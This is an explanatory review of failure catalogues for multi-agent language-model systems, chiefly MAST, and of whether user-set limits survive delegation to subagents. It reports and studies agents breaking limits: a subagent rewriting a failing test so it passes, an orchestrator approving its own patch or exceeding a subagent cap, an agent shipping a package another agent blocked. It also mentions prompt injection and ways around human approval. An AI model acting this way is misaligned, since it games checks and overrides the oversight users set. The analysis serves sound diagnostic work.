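# Why multi-agent language-model systems fail, and whether limits on a task survive delegation

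## How agents divide a task, and what limits a user can set

A multi-agent system is software in which several language-model agents work on one task and pass messages or documents to each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. In each turn of the loop, the model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, such as a web search or a file edit, and reads the result. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of thought, action and observation, which repeats until the agent judges that the task is complete or that it can get no further. All of this text accumulates in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once.

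Developers build multi-agent systems for web research, programming and, more recently, computer-checked mathematics. These systems fail in recurring ways, and since 2024 researchers have catalogued the failures by reading records of runs. One such catalogue is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. What goes wrong when several agents share a task, and how can someone looking at a failed run tell which failure occurred? If the user limits what the agents may touch, who may decide, or how much effort they may spend, does that limit still bind the agents that end up doing the work?

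### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user asks Anthropic's Research feature for a list of companies that build AI agents. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context window, so the plan isn't lost if the context exceeds 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and the system cuts it off. The lead agent then starts several other agents and gives each of them part of the search. Each one runs its own loop of searches and sends back a condensed list. The lead agent combines the lists and starts further agents if it decides it needs more research. Once it has enough, it passes everything to one more agent, which adds the citations before the user gets the answer.

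The orchestrator is the lead agent, which divides the task, instructs other agents and combines their results. The agents it starts are subagents, and each receives written instructions called a brief. Anthropic says a good brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The company's first briefs were less detailed. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

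A handoff is any passing of work from one agent to another. This one request involved many, as agents sent briefs down, returned lists and passed findings to the citation agent. The trace is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and result, and it may be stored in more than one place. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file from the main conversation and deletes it after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Someone who reads only the main conversation sees the brief and the summary that came back, but not the subagent's work in between.

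### Three arrangements

In a fixed assembly line, the developer decides in advance which roles exist and in what order they work. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes one modelled on a software company. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, and an architect turns that into a design with a list of files and interfaces. A project manager divides the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests for it. All five are language models, each with its own name, profile, goal and set of constraints. They communicate by publishing structured documents to a shared pool, and each agent picks out the kinds relevant to its role.

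An engineer in MetaGPT can, in principle, look up the original requirements document, but the roles mostly build on each other's output. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports that, as a side effect, files in MetaGPT's early release ended up where the architect's design had put them, which was not necessarily where the task required them. A user's instruction about where files belong can be lost in this way as work passes from one role to the next.

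*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a task into successive phases of design, coding and testing. Within each phase, two agents discuss a subtask, one instructing and the other responding, until they agree on a solution. The next phase starts with the solutions from earlier phases and a prompt that the developers wrote beforehand. The conversations that produced those solutions are not passed on, because the complete history of all agents and phases would not fit in a context window. If the design agents mention a caveat but leave it out of the agreed design, the coding agents start without it.

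A supervisor with specialists leaves the order open. One agent receives the request and chooses whom to call on from a set of specialists that the developer has defined. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two versions. Either a manager calls the specialists as tools and remains responsible for the reply, or control of the conversation moves to the specialist, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent that then answers directly. (OpenAI reserves the word "handoff" for the transfer of control. Here it has the wider sense given above.)

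When an orchestrator can start subagents at will, nobody fixes their number or their jobs beforehand. The Research feature works this way, and so does Claude Code, where the model decides when to delegate. Since Claude Code version 2.1.172, subagents can also start other subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation. This approach suits work whose steps nobody can predict, but it also allows over-delegation, in which agents start more subagents than a task needs.

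Real systems mix the three. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used agents to turn a theorem from quantum physics into a computer-checked proof. The specialists had set roles, such as library scout, proof writer and simplifier, but the orchestrator chose which ones to use and gave them their tasks, often running many at once. A scout usually worked before the proof writer, so the larger arrangement contained a short assembly line.

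### Why developers split the work

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three reasons to divide a task among agents. The most relevant to what follows is that each agent has a separate context window. For example, a support agent diagnosing a technical fault may have to look up the customer's order. The order history may exceed 2,000 tokens, almost all of them irrelevant to the diagnosis, and they stay in the window and dilute the model's attention. A subagent can read the history in its own window and return only the 50 to 100 relevant tokens.

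The second reason is parallel work. If a question has independent parts, several subagents can pursue them at once and cover more ground than one agent could within its own context window. Anthropic presents this as a gain in thoroughness more than in speed, since total computation goes up. The third reason is specialisation. An agent with 20 or more tools has trouble picking the right one. Some instructions also conflict. A support agent should be patient, for example, while a code reviewer should be critical, and using two agents is simpler than having one keep switching.

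Handoffs between agents lose context and coordination uses tokens, and both Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers to start with a single agent. OpenAI's reasons for adding a specialist include policy isolation, which means giving work that falls under different rules to a separate agent. Delegation can therefore tighten a limit as well as lose one. For example, a subagent that has no way to write to files cannot change them, whatever its instructions are.

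### What a subagent can see

A subagent's separate context window makes it useful but also cuts it off from what the user said. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has already read, and works from a message the main agent writes. Anthropic explains that users can choose a subagent by name, but Claude still writes its prompt. Lu and colleagues' subagents likewise had no access to the orchestrator's conversation and worked only from the instructions, notes and files that came with the assignment.

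A limit that the user stated in conversation reaches the subagent if the orchestrator copies it into the brief. If the orchestrator leaves it out, the subagent has no sign that anything is missing. In Claude Code, the subagent also cannot check with the user, because Claude Code does not give subagents the tool for asking the user questions.

One exception is Claude Code's "fork", a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. Most subagents also load standing project rules, which users keep in a file named CLAUDE.md. The two built-in subagents for exploring code and for planning skip that file, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that has to reach them. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that in its software for building agents, the receiving agent gets the whole conversation history by default, though the developer can filter it. The unfiltered history includes any limit the user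 set in the conversation, but only as one line in a long text.

The orchestrator can also lose the limit before it writes any brief. When a context window fills, many systems replace the older exchanges with a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that this summary may drop a limit the user stated early on, that nothing signals the loss, and that all later reasoning builds on the faulty version. A brief written afterward is unlikely to include the limit.

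Software can enforce a limit even if the subagent doesn't know the limit exists. Claude Code lets a developer give a subagent a list of permitted tools, cap the number of turns it may take, or attach a hook, which is a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, relied on a working convention to keep parallel subagents out of each other's files. Each subagent had its own set of files to edit, but no software enforced this.

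Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue for limits enforced by software. They argue that authority should narrow at each step of a chain of delegation, and that the system should guarantee this without relying on the model's behaviour. Part of their reason is prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in a document that an agent will read. They argue that rules in a prompt are not a reliable defence against this. Software limits can also have gaps. If a developer removes a subagent's file-editing tool but leaves it an unrestricted command line, the subagent can still change files.

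### Four things a specification can contain

The task specification is everything the user or developer says about what the task requires and forbids. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the task, and it lists constraints and cost as separate task characteristics. Sorting the contents of a specification into four kinds helps when diagnosing a failed run.

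A requirement is something the agents must deliver. Scope limits restrict how the agents may go about the task, and include boundaries, role limits and effort limits. A boundary marks something the agents must leave alone. Ibrahim and Li give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. A role limit reserves a decision for a particular agent or person. One is built into Claude Code, where a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's approval when a subagent is waiting for permission. An effort limit caps the money, tokens, turns or subagents the agents may use. Lu and colleagues allowed at most five rounds in each cycle of review and repair.

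The following invented example, which later sections will reuse, has all four. A user asks a multi-agent system to fix a bug in a website's login. The agents may edit only files under src/auth, the folder with the login code, and may not change any tests, including those in that folder. Only a reviewer agent may approve the final patch. The orchestrator may start at most two subagents, not counting the reviewer, which is a permanent part of the system.

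| What the user specified | Kind | An invented breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the login bug | Requirement | The patch leaves the bug in place and users still cannot log in |
| Edit only files under src/auth | Boundary | A subagent edits a file in src/session |
| Do not change tests | Boundary | A subagent rewrites a failing test in src/auth so that it passes |
| Only the reviewer agent approves the final patch | Role limit | The orchestrator approves the patch itself |
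| Start at most two subagents | Effort limit | The orchestrator starts a third subagent to search the server logs |

Suppose the orchestrator tells its first subagent to find out why the login fails, fix it and make sure that all tests pass. The subagent fixes the code, finds that one test still expects the old behaviour, and changes the test. It has followed its instructions but broken the user's ban on changing tests, which was in a conversation it never saw. If anything, the instruction to make all tests pass encouraged the change. A hook that rejects edits to test files would have blocked it, even with the same instructions.

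The breaches also differ in how they can be detected. A user will notice if the login still fails, and the list of changed files shows any edit to a test or to src/session. A skipped review or a third subagent doesn't appear in the patch, so finding either one requires reading the trace. A run can break every scope limit and still fix the bug, in which case the user may see no reason to check.

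## How failure catalogues are built from records of runs

Reading traces is slow. The traces used to build MAST averaged more than 15,000 lines, and nobody can compare hundreds of them from memory. A failure catalogue gives readers a fixed set of labels, so two people can describe the same run in the same terms, and one reader can count how often each failure occurs across many runs. How useful the counts are depends on which runs people read, how they developed the labels, and who or what applied them.

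*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for building MAST in enough detail for others to repeat it. Much of the later work either reuses MAST's labels or starts from what the paper left out.

### From traces to a list of failures

The researchers started with just over 150 traces from five frameworks, at least 30 from each. MetaGPT and ChatDev, the simulated software companies described earlier, wrote small programs such as chess and Sudoku. HyperAgent, in which a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code, fixed bugs in real software. In AppWorld, a supervisor worked with agents that each operated one mock consumer service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2, a general toolkit for building agents, solved school-level word problems. The researchers chose frameworks that differed in structure and purpose, and gave each one the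 kind of task its developers intended rather than tasks designed to break it.

Six experienced annotators each spent more than 20 hours reading traces. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a list. In the first step, open coding, a reader marks a stretch of the trace and writes a short label, or code, for what happened there, inventing a new code when no existing one fits. In the login example from the previous section, a reader might mark the subagent's edit to the test file and write "changes a test so that it passes". The reader also compares each new code with the old ones to see whether they describe the same thing. The annotators stopped at saturation, when further traces produced no new codes, and then grouped related codes into failure modes.

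Saturation shows only that more traces from the same collection have stopped revealing new kinds of failure. In these runs the developers had set the agents' roles beforehand, so over-delegation had little chance to appear. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives another example, from failures that arise when several agents change shared data at once. A detector for one such failure found no cases in 600 of MAST's traces. The paper attributes this result to the kind of run in the collection, since MAST's traces record conversations and tool calls, while the failure occurs in shared state. It judges six of sixteen common ways to arrange agents to be susceptible.

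Cemri and colleagues also deliberately removed inefficiency from the list so that it would cover only correctness. In one AppWorld run, the orchestrator needed the first ten songs of a playlist, which the Spotify agent could have fetched in one call. Instead, the two agents spent ten rounds fetching one song at a time. Such detours can multiply the cost of a task by ten or more, but MAST has no label for them. Starting too many subagents would be labelled a breach of the task specification if the user had set a cap, but otherwise would probably get no label.

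### Getting readers to agree

Codes are of little use if another reader would apply them differently. Three annotators therefore took the draft list, labelled the same five traces independently, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck, which is high when most answers are "no". Suppose two annotators decide, for each of 14 failure modes, whether it occurs in a trace, and each answers "yes" 15% of the time. If they answered at random, they would both say "yes" in about 2% of cases and both say "no" in about 72%, so they would agree 74.5% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, then

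κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.8 count as strong.

The first round gave a kappa of 0.24. The three annotators then discussed the five traces until they agreed on every mode in each, rewording, splitting, merging, adding and deleting modes as they went. They labelled five new traces and reached 0.92, then five more and reached 0.84. The published figure of 0.88 matches the average of the last two rounds.

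Each round used new traces, so the annotators couldn't rely on remembering what they had decided about the old ones. Still, the same three people had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, and ten traces is a small test. Someone working only from the written definitions may well agree with them less often. Cemri and colleagues also ran a harder test on two frameworks they hadn't used to make the list, OpenManus and Magentic-One (Microsoft's general-purpose system for web and file tasks). With the definitions fixed, kappa was 0.79.

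Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, checked their own, much larger catalogue of 65 failure types with a second annotator, who practised on separate material and then labelled 230 failures without seeing the first annotator's answers. Kappa was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the type of label. Having so many failure types makes agreement harder, but a newcomer to any catalogue should probably expect a kappa closer to these figures than to 0.88.

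### The fourteen modes and their shares

MAST groups its failure modes under system design (44.2% of labels), inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) and task verification (23.5%). The table keeps MAST's numbering because other papers refer to the modes by number. It also gives the shares from an earlier version, which are still in circulation.

| Category | Mode | What happens | Current share | Earlier share |
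|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a constraint or misses a requirement of the task | 11.8% | 10.98% |
| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned duties, for example by acting as another agent | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a completed step | 15.7% | 17.14% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% | 3.33% |
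| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% | 9.82% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% | 2.33% |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information when it could have asked | 6.8% | 11.65% |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task's objective | 7.4% | 7.15% |
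| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that could affect another's decisions and doesn't share it | 0.8% | 1.66% |
| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent reported or advised | 1.9% | 0.17% |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% | 13.98% |
| Task verification | 3.1 Premature termination | Agents stop before they have met the objective or exchanged what they need | 6.2% | 7.82% |
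| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the check on the result | 8.2% | 6.82% |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | An agent checks the work but the check fails to catch an error | 9.1% | 6.66% |

Two of the mathematics runs show how the labels work. In one, the assistant correctly explained that a problem about ribbon and gift bows lacked the numbers needed to solve it, but the other agent kept telling it to continue (mode 1.5). In the other, the problem asked how large an audience one concertgoer had reported. The problem stated the answer, 48, but the agents calculated how much the concertgoer had overstated the number and answered 8 (mode 2.3).

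A MAST label applies to a whole run. Other datasets, such as TRAIL and Who&When, also mark where in the run the failure occurred.

The shares add up to 100% because they are percentages of all labels, and a run can have several labels. A mode with a 15.7% share may therefore occur in far more than 15.7% of runs. A mode's share can also fall because other failures become more common. Cemri and colleagues made 400 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT with two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, or 100 for each pairing of framework and model if the runs were divided evenly. In ChatDev, step repetition occurred in 96 runs with Qwen and 97 with CodeLlama. It made up 33% of the labels with Qwen but only 12% with CodeLlama, because the CodeLlama runs had 801 labels in all and the Qwen runs had 293.

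A label doesn't imply that the run failed, either. In one comparison, MetaGPT disobeyed the task specification in 33.3% of its successful runs and 16.7% of its failed ones. The percentages fit a total of only 30 runs, with the label on four of 12 successful runs and three of 18 failed ones, which would be too few to support any conclusion. The finding that information withholding appears almost exclusively in failed runs needs the same caution, because it seems to rest on one run in each of two frameworks.

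The category names suggest causes that the labels cannot establish. An agent may disobey a specification because the workflow is badly designed, or because the model understood the instruction and didn't follow it. Cemri and colleagues mention both possibilities but classify both under system design. Reasoning-action mismatch, the largest mode under inter-agent misalignment, can occur with only one agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) kept this mode in an altered form when it adapted MAST to agents that work alone, but dropped the role mode. Modes 2.4 and 2.5, the two in which one agent plainly fails to pass on or take in information, together make up 2.7% of labels.

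Mode 1.1 is the failure mode most relevant to limits on a task. It covers both missed requirements and broken limits, so its 11.8% figure does not measure how often agents broke limits.

### What the judge's errors do to a count

People labelled only a small part of the final dataset, and an LLM judge (a language model that labels or grades traces in place of a human) labelled the rest. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some worked examples, and had it label which modes occurred in each trace. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.58 without the examples and 0.77 with them. The labelling cost about $1.80 a trace on average.

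The judge's precision, the proportion of its labels that the humans had also given, was 0.833. Its recall, the proportion of the humans' labels that it found, was 0.77. If the judge returns 100 labels at these rates, about 83 are right and 17 are wrong. The 83 correct labels are 77% of those the humans would have given, so the humans would have given about 108, and the judge missed 25 of them. The two totals are close despite these 42 mistakes because the wrong labels nearly offset the missed ones.

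The judge's 94% accuracy makes it look better at finding failures than it is, because most of its answers are "absent". If 42 mistakes make up 6% of the answers, there were about 700 answers, and only about 16% of them should have been "present". A judge that always answered "absent" would have been right about 84% of the time.

These overall figures don't show how well the judge recognises any particular mode. The test used the five traces from the third round of human labelling, which gives 70 answers across 14 modes. By the same arithmetic, only about 11 of those should have been "present". That is fewer than the number of modes, so several modes probably never came up in the test.

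The judge's errors are a serious problem for counts of rare modes. Information withholding accounts for fewer than one label in a hundred. If 17 labels in every hundred are wrong, errors could account for every case the judge reported, and the judge could also have missed several times that number. Counts of common modes such as step repetition are more reliable, but still uncertain. Some modes with similar symptoms tended to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated judge may be confusing them.

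Human labels are incomplete too. *MASIF* (2026) used a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from MAST. Two people then audited 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the judge had missed. Only five of the 21 appeared in both audits, so there were probably others that neither person noticed.

Judges can also disagree with each other. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, built a test suite of 12 multi-agent systems and sorted failures by what was wrong with the final output. They gave three judge models the same responses, correct answers and definitions of each failure type. The judges often agreed on whether a run had broadly succeeded, but differed substantially on the type of failure. When one system replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B labelled the reply an empty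 prediction, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact or entity. Both labels are defensible, which suggests that the definitions needed a rule for refusals. Rewriting the definitions, as the MAST annotators did after their first round, might help more than using a better judge.

The three judges also had trouble with crashes and timeouts, because they worked after the fact, without signals from the running system. In one kind of run, a review loop kept producing the correct answer but never delivered it as a final output. A judge could mark such a run as a success because the answer appeared in the history, although the user had received nothing. A trace meant for a judge should therefore include errors, time limits and the reason the run ended, as well as the agents' messages.

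Newer judges may do better. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, human annotators agreed with the judge's main MAST label on 35 of 40 failed runs. Agreement ranged from seven out of ten in one setup to ten out of ten in two others. With so few runs, that variation could be chance, but anyone who compares two systems by their labels should check the judge on both, because a difference in counts may come from the judge making more mistakes on one system. The same problem arises when a developer counts failures before and after a repair, as Cemri and colleagues did with ChatDev and AG2.

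### Why published figures for MAST differ

Papers quote different numbers for MAST, mostly because the catalogue has changed. A 2025 workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, listed 18 failure modes in four categories, based on five systems and the work of four annotators. The next version had 14 modes in three categories, based on more than 200 traces from seven frameworks and the work of six annotators. It called the first category "specification issues" and gave category shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. The NeurIPS 2025 conference version, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, renamed that category "system design issues", expanded the dataset to more than 1,600 traces, and gave shares of 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%.

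*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the older version's shares a year later. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks at handoffs, omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they differ between revisions.

The figures for some failure modes changed a good deal between versions. Failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.65% to 6.8%, and ignoring another agent's input rose from 0.17% to 1.9%. These shifts are poor evidence that agents' behavior changed, because the two versions are based on different collections of runs. The choice of tasks alone can change the failure counts. Using the same framework (AG2) and model (GPT-4o), Cemri and colleagues counted 0.53 system-design failures per run on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems.

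The number of traces in the dataset also varies between copies. *ToMAS* (2026) used a public release with 1,642 traces, accessed in August 2026, while *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* used a revision with 1,242. The difference of 400 equals the number of runs with the two small open models, so the smaller copy may lack those runs. Anyone who computes new figures from the data should record the revision they used.

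The failure shares in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly come from MAST and should not count as a replication. The paper applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, and it gives a full list of shares "across our trajectories". All 14 are identical to MAST's current shares, including 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, although these agents worked alone.

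### Newer models

The runs in MAST used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two small open models. All are well behind the agents in use at the end of 2026, so the shares are best treated as historical. The definitions have lasted better, and researchers have applied them to newer models.

Jha and colleagues reported their own results for Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was the most common failure with all three, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and only 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. It was common in both successful and failed runs, and some of it may be a normal part of exploring a problem. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

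Cemri and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from ChatDev and MetaGPT, where verification failures were also frequent in successful runs and looked non-fatal. The studies differ in tasks and models, and the earlier comparison was very small. Such comparisons also risk circularity, because a judge told that a run ended in a wrong answer can easily label any earlier check incorrect. Cemri and colleagues withheld the outcome from their judge in this comparison, and anyone repeating it should do the same.

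A system's arrangement can change its failure profile as much as the model does. In *Ask Your Advisor*, verification failures were common in every setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. When the working agent did not control when it received advice, it often ignored the advice, although ignored input is one of the rarest failure modes in MAST. When agents exchange no messages, several of the inter-agent modes cannot occur, so a low count for them does not show that the system works well.

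Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, went back to open coding and made a new list of failures. They collected more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and each had private files and instructions. Software first tagged events such as which agents had contacted each other. The researchers then coded the traces until their categories stabilised, and checked the most important labels against logs of what each agent had done. The logs let them test claims such as "I have no access", which can't be checked from the messages alone.

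One of their 20 modes, "scope distortion", directly concerns limits under delegation. An agent passes on part of a task but drops, narrows or broadens a limit, such as a price ceiling or a required approval, and an unauthorised action follows. MAST has no equivalent, so an annotator would have to label such a case as disobeying the task specification or withholding information. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that the failure occurs and give no rate for it. Their agents also acted for separate parties, so the finding may not apply to subagents that all work for one user.

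### Catalogues built from other evidence

MAST can include only failures that appear in traces of benchmark tasks, and researchers who start from other material produce different lists. Li and colleagues collected 397 failures from the research literature and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. Failures of an external tool or service were the largest type on GitHub, at 26.3%, but made up 2.8% of those in the literature, where planning and perception failures were more prominent. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. When they inspected 50 of the failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39.

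This makes the GitHub catalogue the better starting point when a tool call returns an error or a service is down. It also separates an agent that sent a bad request from a service that rejected a good one, and the two need different repairs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together. Bug reports also over-represent failures that people notice. In Ma and colleagues' runs, about 75% of failures were silent: the system finished normally and returned a plausible but unusable answer. People probably also file few bug reports when an agent breaks a scope limit without affecting the result.

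Developers who want a quick picture of how their own system fails can have a model read the logs and assign the failure codes. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the system of that name, used GPT-4o to describe what had gone wrong in the logs, assign codes and merge similar ones. Repeated unproductive actions and insufficient verification were among the most common codes, and both resemble failure modes that the MAST annotators later found by hand. The method takes little human work and produces codes that fit the system, but their definitions are untested, so counts from two systems are hard to compare.

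Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The team drew on its attacks on agent systems and on discussions with other experts. The taxonomy covers both safety and security, and includes incorrect permissions and ways around human approval, which correspond to the boundaries and role limits discussed earlier. It helps identify what someone could make the agents do, whereas MAST is little help with that because nobody was attacking the systems in its runs. The taxonomy does not show how often any of these failures happens in ordinary use.

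In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, identified six failure modes by reasoning about what can go wrong when one organisation runs many agents together. One is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same model share blind spots and fail together. An annotator reading one trace at a time could easily miss this, because each agent's mistake looks like an ordinary error and the other agents' agreement looks like confirmation. A list made this way can't show how often each failure occurs, but a developer can use it to plan tests before there are any traces to read.

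## Working out which part of a specification was broken

Two of MAST's 14 failure modes concern disobeyed instructions. "Disobey task specification" makes up 11.8% of all labels and "disobey role specification" 1.5%. Neither figure measures how often agents exceed the limits on a task, because both are shares of labels rather than runs, and both labels cover work that an agent failed to do as well as things it should have left alone.

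### From shares of labels to numbers of runs

Cemri and colleagues' 400 runs with two small open models show how much a label's share of all labels can differ from the percentage of runs with that label. The table gives the number of runs with each label, assuming 100 runs for each pairing of framework and model. The figure below each number is the label's share of all labels in that pairing.

| | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
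|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with task disobedience | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| Share of labels | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| Runs with role disobedience | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Share of labels | 1.4% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 2.1% |

Task disobedience occurs in 217 of the 400 runs (54%), but it makes up only 11.5% of their labels because the runs average nearly five labels each. That share is almost the same as in the full dataset. Role disobedience makes up only 1.5% of labels, but it occurred in 45 of 100 runs of ChatDev with CodeLlama.

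How often a system disobeys its task specification depends on both the framework and the model, and the two interact. When both frameworks ran on Qwen, MetaGPT disobeyed the specification about a third as often as ChatDev, but when both ran on CodeLlama, MetaGPT disobeyed it more often. Cemri and colleagues credit MetaGPT's written operating procedures for its good adherence with the stronger GPT-4o. A model that can't follow those procedures may gain little from them, though the counts don't establish that. An LLM judge produced all of these labels, so the large gaps are more reliable than the exact numbers.

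A count can also depend on how many labels each run may have. *Ask Your Advisor* gives each failed run every MAST label that applies, plus one primary label for the main failure. Since each failed run has only one primary label, shares of primary labels are also shares of failed runs. They are a poor measure of broken limits, though, because editing a forbidden file usually doesn't cause a run to fail. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, also gives the critical failure a single label. A count of broken limits should allow several labels per run and include successful runs.

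### Missed requirements and broken limits

MAST defines task disobedience as a failure to adhere to the "constraints or requirements" of a task, so a missing feature and a forbidden edit get the same label. The definition also includes the phrase "leading to suboptimal or incorrect outcomes", so under a strict reading, an agent that breaks a limit but still delivers a correct result hasn't committed this failure. One annotator might label the rewritten login test in the earlier example as task disobedience, and another might not because users can now log in.

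The examples Cemri and colleagues give are about the product. In one, a user asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The program picked its words from a fixed list. The researchers then made the prompt more explicit, asking for a game that had no fixed word bank and chose a new word at random each day. ChatDev again used a fixed list and introduced new errors. In another example, MetaGPT wrote a chess program, but its first tests didn't cover the movement restrictions of pieces other than pawns.

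By the terms used here, ChatDev's agents missed a requirement and did not break a limit when they ignored the Wordle instruction. The instruction is worded as a prohibition, but it describes the program the user wanted, and the agents did not touch anything that was off limits.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the user would object if the agents did the forbidden thing and then undid it before delivering the result. If ChatDev had drafted the game with a fixed list and later removed the list, the user would not object. If a subagent rewrote a login test, ran the test suite and then restored the original, the final patch would leave the test unchanged, but the subagent would still have broken the ban on changing tests. The same question helps with ambiguous instructions. "Don't add any packages" may describe the finished program or be meant to protect the user's computer. If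 the user would object to an agent installing a package and removing it afterwards, the instruction is a boundary.

Most of the failures in MAST's 11.8% are probably missed requirements. Its tasks were mainly to write small programs, fix bugs and solve mathematics problems. Such tasks seldom come with rules about what the agents may touch or spend, so the agents probably had few limits to break. Cemri and colleagues don't report how the 11.8% divides between missed requirements and broken limits.

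Other catalogues and tools have the same problem. *AgentRx* has a single category for failing to follow instructions or an agreed plan. *Maat* proposes to catch task disobedience by comparing the output with a reference, which could find a fixed word list but would miss a test that a subagent rewrote and then restored. The task disobedience label also doesn't show that delegation caused the failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* kept the label when it adapted MAST to agents that work alone, because a single agent can ignore an instruction it was given directly.

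### Who was allowed to decide

The definition of role disobedience is similarly ambiguous because it covers the "responsibilities and constraints" of a role. An agent that neglects its duties gets the same label as one that takes over somebody else's decision.

ChatDev provides a clear case of a role breach. One of its agents, the chief product officer, discusses the design with another, the chief executive. Cemri and colleagues found runs in which the product officer ended the discussion without the chief executive's consent, before the two had fully dealt with the task's constraints. This would have been a role breach even if the design had been perfect, because the decision to stop belonged to the chief executive.

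ChatDev's original prompt described the chief executive as a leader and an active decision-maker, but it had no rule about who could end a discussion, and the software accepted a closing signal from either agent. Cemri and colleagues tried a repair that added the chief executive's authority to the prompt. Before that, an annotator had to infer it from the job titles. Annotators are more likely to disagree about implied limits, so it helps to record whether each role limit was written, enforced by software or only implied.

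Another of their examples is much milder, because the agent exceeded its duties without taking a decision away from anyone. In HyperAgent, an agent called the Navigator searches the code and reports to a Planner. While working on a bug in a plotting library, the Navigator also considered possible fixes, which was not its job, and didn't pass them on. The researchers labelled this role disobedience and information withholding.

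The correct label can also depend on whether an agent has authority or only gives advice. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a software release in which a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but a release engineer agent shipped it anyway. If the release needed the security agent's approval, the engineer broke a role limit. If the security agent was only an adviser, MAST's "ignored other agent's input" fits better. In the login example, the user said that only the reviewer may approve the patch, so an orchestrator that approves it has broken a role limit, even if the reviewer would have agreed.

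### Whether other labels can stand in for broken limits

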